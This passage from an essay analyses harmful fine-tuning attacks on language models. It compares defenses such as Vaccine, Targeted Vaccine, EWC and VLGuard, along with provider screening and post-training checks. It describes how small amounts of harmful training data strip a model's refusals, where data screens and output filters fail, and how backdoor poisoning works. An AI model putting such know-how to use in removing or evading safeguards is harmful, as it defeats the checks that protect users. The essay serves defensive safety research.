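| Closed fine-tuning API | Customer, subject to screening | Mostly provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Good for the service, poor for the fine-tuned model |
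| Customer-written training | Customer | Customer | Customer's procedure on the provider's machines | Provider | Provider | Weaker: only the controls around the training remain |
| Stolen weights | Thief | Thief | Thief | Developer and thief | Thief | Poor |
| Open weights | Whoever holds the copy | Holder | Holder | Everyone | Holder | Poor against attackers, better against accidents |

A harmful prompt does not change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts with the same defenses as the last one. Similarly, a vaccinated person who is exposed to a virus usually keeps their immunity.

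*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* contrasts harmful fine-tuning with backdoor attacks, in which an attacker implants a hidden trigger before release and has to keep the defender from finding it. A developer who finds the poisoned data can retrain without it. But poisoning damages the model while the developer is still building its defenses, so it is more like a contaminated vaccine than a later infection.

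Some training methods in a closed fine-tuning API give the customer more influence than others. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method in which the customer defines a grader that scores the model's answers, and OpenAI trains the model to earn higher scores. The customer therefore sets much of the objective, but OpenAI still runs the training.

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets customers write their own training procedure out of basic operations, which the company runs on its own machines. A defense therefore can't assume a standard objective or a moderate learning rate. Thinking Machines accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than prompting alone, but considers it less risky than releasing weights, because the provider can monitor use, keep its guardrails and revoke access. That comparison is most convincing for a model whose weights are secret. Tinker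 launched with open-weight models, which customers can download and train elsewhere if the company turns them away.

Someone who steals a closed model can do everything with it that someone who downloads an open model can. A developer could immunize a closed model in case somebody steals it, but any loss of ability, such as the one TAR caused, would then affect every paying user, even if nobody ever stole the model.

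A developer's control over released weights is mostly contractual. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids attempts to circumvent, disable or remove a model's protective measures. The company can enforce this against violators it identifies, but the policy doesn't make it any harder to train those measures away.

### A customer with a partly harmful file

The closed API is the setting for which Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine, the method that trains a model to keep refusing while something disturbs its internal activity. The provider first gives the model safety training, using harmful prompts paired with safe answers. A customer then uploads n examples, of which a share p is harmful:

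training data = (1 − p) × ordinary examples + p × harmful examples.

The provider fine-tunes the model on this mixture and serves the result. The provider doesn't know p, and it can't prepare for the particular file because the file doesn't exist yet during safety training. The customer doesn't have to be malicious, and may have collected the examples from the internet without knowing what is in them.

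The main experiment used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and the customer's task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. The file had 1,000 examples, so p = 0.05 means 50 harmful ones. After fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues gave the model 500 harmful prompts it had not seen and used a classifier to count the unsafe answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that were unsafe.

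At p = 0.05, the harmful score was 52.6% with ordinary safety training and 42.8% with Vaccine. The paper reports this as a reduction of "up to 9.8%", meaning 9.8 percentage points, or a little under a fifth of the unsafe answers. Vaccine had little effect on the customer's task, lowering accuracy on the film reviews by at most 1.8 points.

Most of that gap, however, does not come from harmful data. When the customer's file was entirely clean, the scores were already 48.6% with ordinary safety training and 42.4% with Vaccine, a difference of 6.2 points. Adding 5% harmful examples raised the score by 4.0 points with ordinary training and by 0.4 with Vaccine, a small but real sign of resistance. At p = 0.2 that resistance was gone. The scores rose to 60.0% with ordinary training and 56.6% with Vaccine, so the defended model had worsened more from its clean starting point (14.2 points against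 11.4). The remaining gap of 3.4 points is 17 answers out of 500, and two scores near 50% can easily differ by that much through chance.

Huang and colleagues reply that a file with so much harmful data is less common and that ordinary screening would catch it more easily. This is a fair answer for a provider, but it means that Vaccine depends on a second defense.

The results also varied with the customer's task. Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 13.8 points on a set of general instructions, more than the headline figure, but by only 3.4 points on grade-school mathematics, where the defended model still gave unsafe answers to 65% of the harmful prompts.

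These absolute levels are a bigger problem than the size of the reduction. In one comparison, the Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8% even before it was trained on any customer data. No commercial provider would want to serve a model that answers two in five harmful requests, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Vaccine would affect a model with good safety training.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that part of the weakness came from Vaccine's design. In their setup, disturbing all 32 layers during safety training gave a harmful score of 23.75%, while disturbing only about the first 20 gave 14.60%. Their version therefore chooses which layers to disturb by how strongly they respond to harmful examples. It also uses less memory, so a 7-billion-weight model can be trained on a consumer graphics card.

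Later work suggests that defenses work better against this kind of customer than against an attacker who has the weights. Booster, for example, did well in the TamperBench experiments only when few of the training examples were harmful.

### Defenses before, during and after the customer's training

Liu and colleagues sort defenses by when the provider applies them, which also determines who pays for them. The provider applies Vaccine and Booster before any customer arrives, so it pays for them once. Defenses applied during or after fine-tuning add work to every job, but they can respond to what the customer has uploaded.

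The simplest thing a provider can do with a file is to remove the examples that look harmful. If a screen catches a fraction c of the harmful examples and leaves the ordinary ones alone, the harmful share of what remains is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

Suppose 20% of a file of 1,000 examples is harmful and screening catches nine in ten of the harmful ones. It removes 180 examples, and the other 20 make up about 2.4% of the remaining 820. Vaccine did nothing useful at 20%, but defenses of this kind have had some success at around 2.4%, so screening and such a defense can complement each other. Twenty examples may still be too many, though, since ten were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023.

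During training, a provider can limit how far the weights move. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does this by estimating which weights mattered most for an earlier task and penalizing changes to them. In the Vaccine experiments, EWC on its own kept the harmful score at 50.6% whatever the share of harmful data. But it also reduced accuracy on the customer's film-review task to 88.6% with a clean file and 80.6% when a fifth of the file was harmful, compared with about 94% for ordinary fine-tuning.

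Huang and colleagues also combined EWC with Vaccine and varied the strength of the penalty. On film reviews, a moderate penalty lowered the harmful score from 48.2% to 44.6% and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points. On mathematics, only the strongest penalty made a large difference, lowering the harmful score from 69.4% to 42.8%. But it also reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 6.2%, compared with 2.2% before the customer's training. At that setting, the penalty protected the model mainly by preventing it from learning the customer's task.

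During training, a provider can also mix examples of good behavior into any customer's file. VLGuard, which takes this approach, made little difference in the same experiments when 10% or less of the data was harmful, and Vaccine, the immunization method, did better at those levels. When 20% of the data was harmful, the heaviest attack in the comparison, VLGuard lowered the harmful score from 60.0% to 53.6%, while Vaccine lowered it to 56.6%.

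After training, the provider can repair the weights, test the model and refuse to serve it if it fails, or serve it behind filters. The tests have to measure safety directly, because a model that does its job well may still have lost its safeguards. With ordinary safety training, accuracy on film reviews stayed between 94% and 95% however much harmful data the file contained.

### What providers offer and check in late 2026

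Providers still sell fine-tuning of leading closed models, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve service in stages and has been retiring the models behind it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists o4-mini, the only model the company's guide listed for reinforcement fine-tuning, for shutdown on October 23, 2026, along with its fine-tuned versions.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has instead extended its fine-tuning service. In February 2026, it said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that current customers could keep training both models and that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions. In May, it announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 with restricted access. Google offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes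 an optional evaluation after the tuning job.

The most detailed public account of safety checks is Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't establish what Microsoft does for GPT-5. The process has two gates:

1. Before training, an automatic check looks through the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds material above a set level of severity, the job fails.
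2. After training, the system holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content of the same kinds. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model.

Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers can't change them. It doesn't charge for a job that fails at either gate. This is fair to an honest customer who made a mistake, but it also means that an attacker pays no training fee for a blocked attack. The protection comes from the block itself, whereas immunization of released weights depends on raising the attacker's costs.

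OpenAI tests customers' finished models in 13 categories, such as harassment, advice on committing illicit acts and instructions for self-harm. It blocks a model that fails too many examples in any category and tells the customer which categories the model failed. None of the 13 is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, the subjects that dominate research on open weights, though the category for illicit acts could cover some requests about both.

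Some providers make broader assurances. When Anthropic opened fine-tuning of its Claude 3 Haiku model on Amazon's Bedrock service in 2024, it wrote that its technique preserved the model family's low risk of harmful outputs. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* illustrates the benefits of fine-tuning with a model for moderating online comments, whose accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%. That example shows why screening data is difficult, since a company that wants a model to recognize insults and threats will probably need to train it on many examples of them.

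False alarms are a practical problem even for less awkward files. Customers on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread called *Fine-tuning blocked*, complained that the company had rejected files they considered clean. One objected that the same dataset could pass and then fail a month later. Nobody outside can check those files, so the complaints don't establish an error rate. But a little arithmetic makes them plausible. If a screen wrongly flags one ordinary example in a thousand, and a single flag is enough to reject a file, then the chance that a clean file of 1,000 examples fails is

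1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A provider can avoid this by tolerating a few flags, but some harmful examples will then get through. Checking training or inference examples one at a time also has a limit that better classifiers won't remove. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that this kind of checking is limited in principle as a defense.

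Output filters can still be applied after fine-tuning changes a model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reserves the right to run automatic classifiers on what users send to models and what the models return, possibly including models that customers have fine-tuned on Bedrock. The classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so the customer's training doesn't alter them. They can still miss harmful text, because a fine-tuned model may produce text unlike anything they were built to catch.

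Providers can also withdraw a model entirely. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it may act faster when safety requires it. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on October 23, 2026, including any harmful versions that customers had made through the API.

### The service as the immune system

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's API, the customer's data still changes the weights. If the data removes the model's refusals, the fine-tuned model is as defenseless as a downloaded model that someone has stripped of them. The provider still has the original weights, the screens and tests, the filters on outputs and the staff who can shut the model down. The vaccine analogy therefore applies to the provider's whole service, which resembles an immune system, rather than to the model alone.

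On this reading, most of the reasons the vaccine analogy fails for open weights no longer apply. The defender acts repeatedly. The customer usually chooses the data but not the optimizer or the full procedure, and can change the weights only through the provider's training. A customer can try again after a failure, as an attacker with a saved copy can, but each attempt must go through the same service. Philosophers' account of immunity as a continuous, regulated activity also fits a monitored service much better than a file on a disk.

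When a provider updates its screens and tests with examples of earlier attacks, it does something similar to vaccinating its service. Training the model itself to resist attacks, as Vaccine does, protects one component of the service.

However, a provider that controls training can still retain little information about past attacks. Microsoft doesn't store training data in connection with its safety evaluations and keeps only the final decision on whether a customer may deploy the model. AWS describes its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review of inputs or outputs. Customers have good reasons to want this privacy, since a hospital's training file, for example, may contain patient records. But a provider that keeps only the final decision has less to learn from when a similar attack returns. This conflict between protecting privacy and remembering past attacks has no obvious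 parallel in the body's immune system.

A provider's control of training does not protect anyone from an attacker who switches to an open-weight model. Its benefit to the public therefore depends on how far the provider's closed models are ahead of open ones.

The vaccine analogy fits best when the provider controls training, but immunization may be least needed in that setting. Rosati and colleagues focused on released weights partly because a defender who controls the training platform has simple and inexpensive alternatives, such as filtering the data, moderating the outputs or deleting the model.

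Immunization may still be useful in this setting, even though it is least needed here. Screens are most likely to miss harmful data when there is little of it, which is also when Vaccine and Booster have looked most effective. An immunized model costs the provider nothing extra per job, and it may still refuse when a filter has failed. It is worth having if it stops attacks that the other layers let through, which can't be determined by testing each defense separately. A useful experiment would run the same partly harmful files through a service with screening, tests and filters, once with an immunized model and once with an ordinary one, and count the harmful answers that reach the customer.

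### Safeguards lost by accident

Many of the people who weaken a model's safeguards through fine-tuning may not intend to. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a policy brief that fine-tuning on completely harmless, widely used datasets also weakened safety to some extent. A company could upload ordinary customer-service conversations and receive a model that refuses less than before.

It is uncertain how much harmless data weakens safety training, and the early results don't agree. Huang and colleagues found that harmless data alone could not efficiently break the safety training on any of the three tasks they simulated. The Vaccine model's harmful score was 43.8% before fine-tuning on film reviews in one comparison, and 42.4% after fine-tuning on a clean file in the main experiment. However, their model began with weak safeguards, so fine-tuning could weaken them less than it could a commercial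 chatbot's. The customer's task may matter too, since teaching a model to label film reviews is quite different from teaching it to follow any instruction helpfully.

When customers fine-tune a model through an API, the provider's test after training should catch the worst behavior, whatever caused it. Nobody is required to run such a test on an open-weight model, so a small firm that adapts one may never find out that its model now gives dangerous advice to a distressed customer.

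Rosati and colleagues, in their February 2026 study of training speed, distinguish two situations that discussions of tamper resistance often confuse. In the "safety regime", nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, which is meant to prevent accidental misuse and help developers act responsibly. In the "security regime", there are motivated attackers with varying skill and money. The study's own method, SpecDef, works only in the safety regime.

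Much of the argument from control no longer applies in the safety regime, where the holder of the copy wants to keep its safeguards. The holder still chooses the data, the objective and the learning rate, but has no reason to search for a combination that removes the refusals, or to run an attack 40 times and keep the worst result. A safeguard that an attacker could remove in 66 steps might last for years at a company that never tries to remove it. The holder is also roughly like a vaccinated person, who has the protection and wants to keep it. The vaccine analogy therefore depends on what the holder wants as well as on who holds the weights, although even a well-meaning holder's model can't repair itself.

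A defense against accidental damage must keep the model trainable, which is optional in a defense against attackers, because the users it protects downloaded the model to adapt it. SpecDef would prevent the damage only by preventing the fine-tuning as well. These users need a model that learns their harmless task and still refuses harmful requests as reliably as it did before. A defense could pass a test with harmful data without having that property, so resistance to harmful examples isn't quite the right target.

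Honest users have alternatives to immunization. They can keep the original file, mix safety examples into their own data and test the result, as a provider would. A company with a capable technical team may do better this way than by relying on immunization, because it can see whether the safeguards survived. But users have to know that training on harmless data can damage the safeguards, and they have to spend time looking for the damage. Protection that comes with the downloaded file would also reach people who don't know to check.
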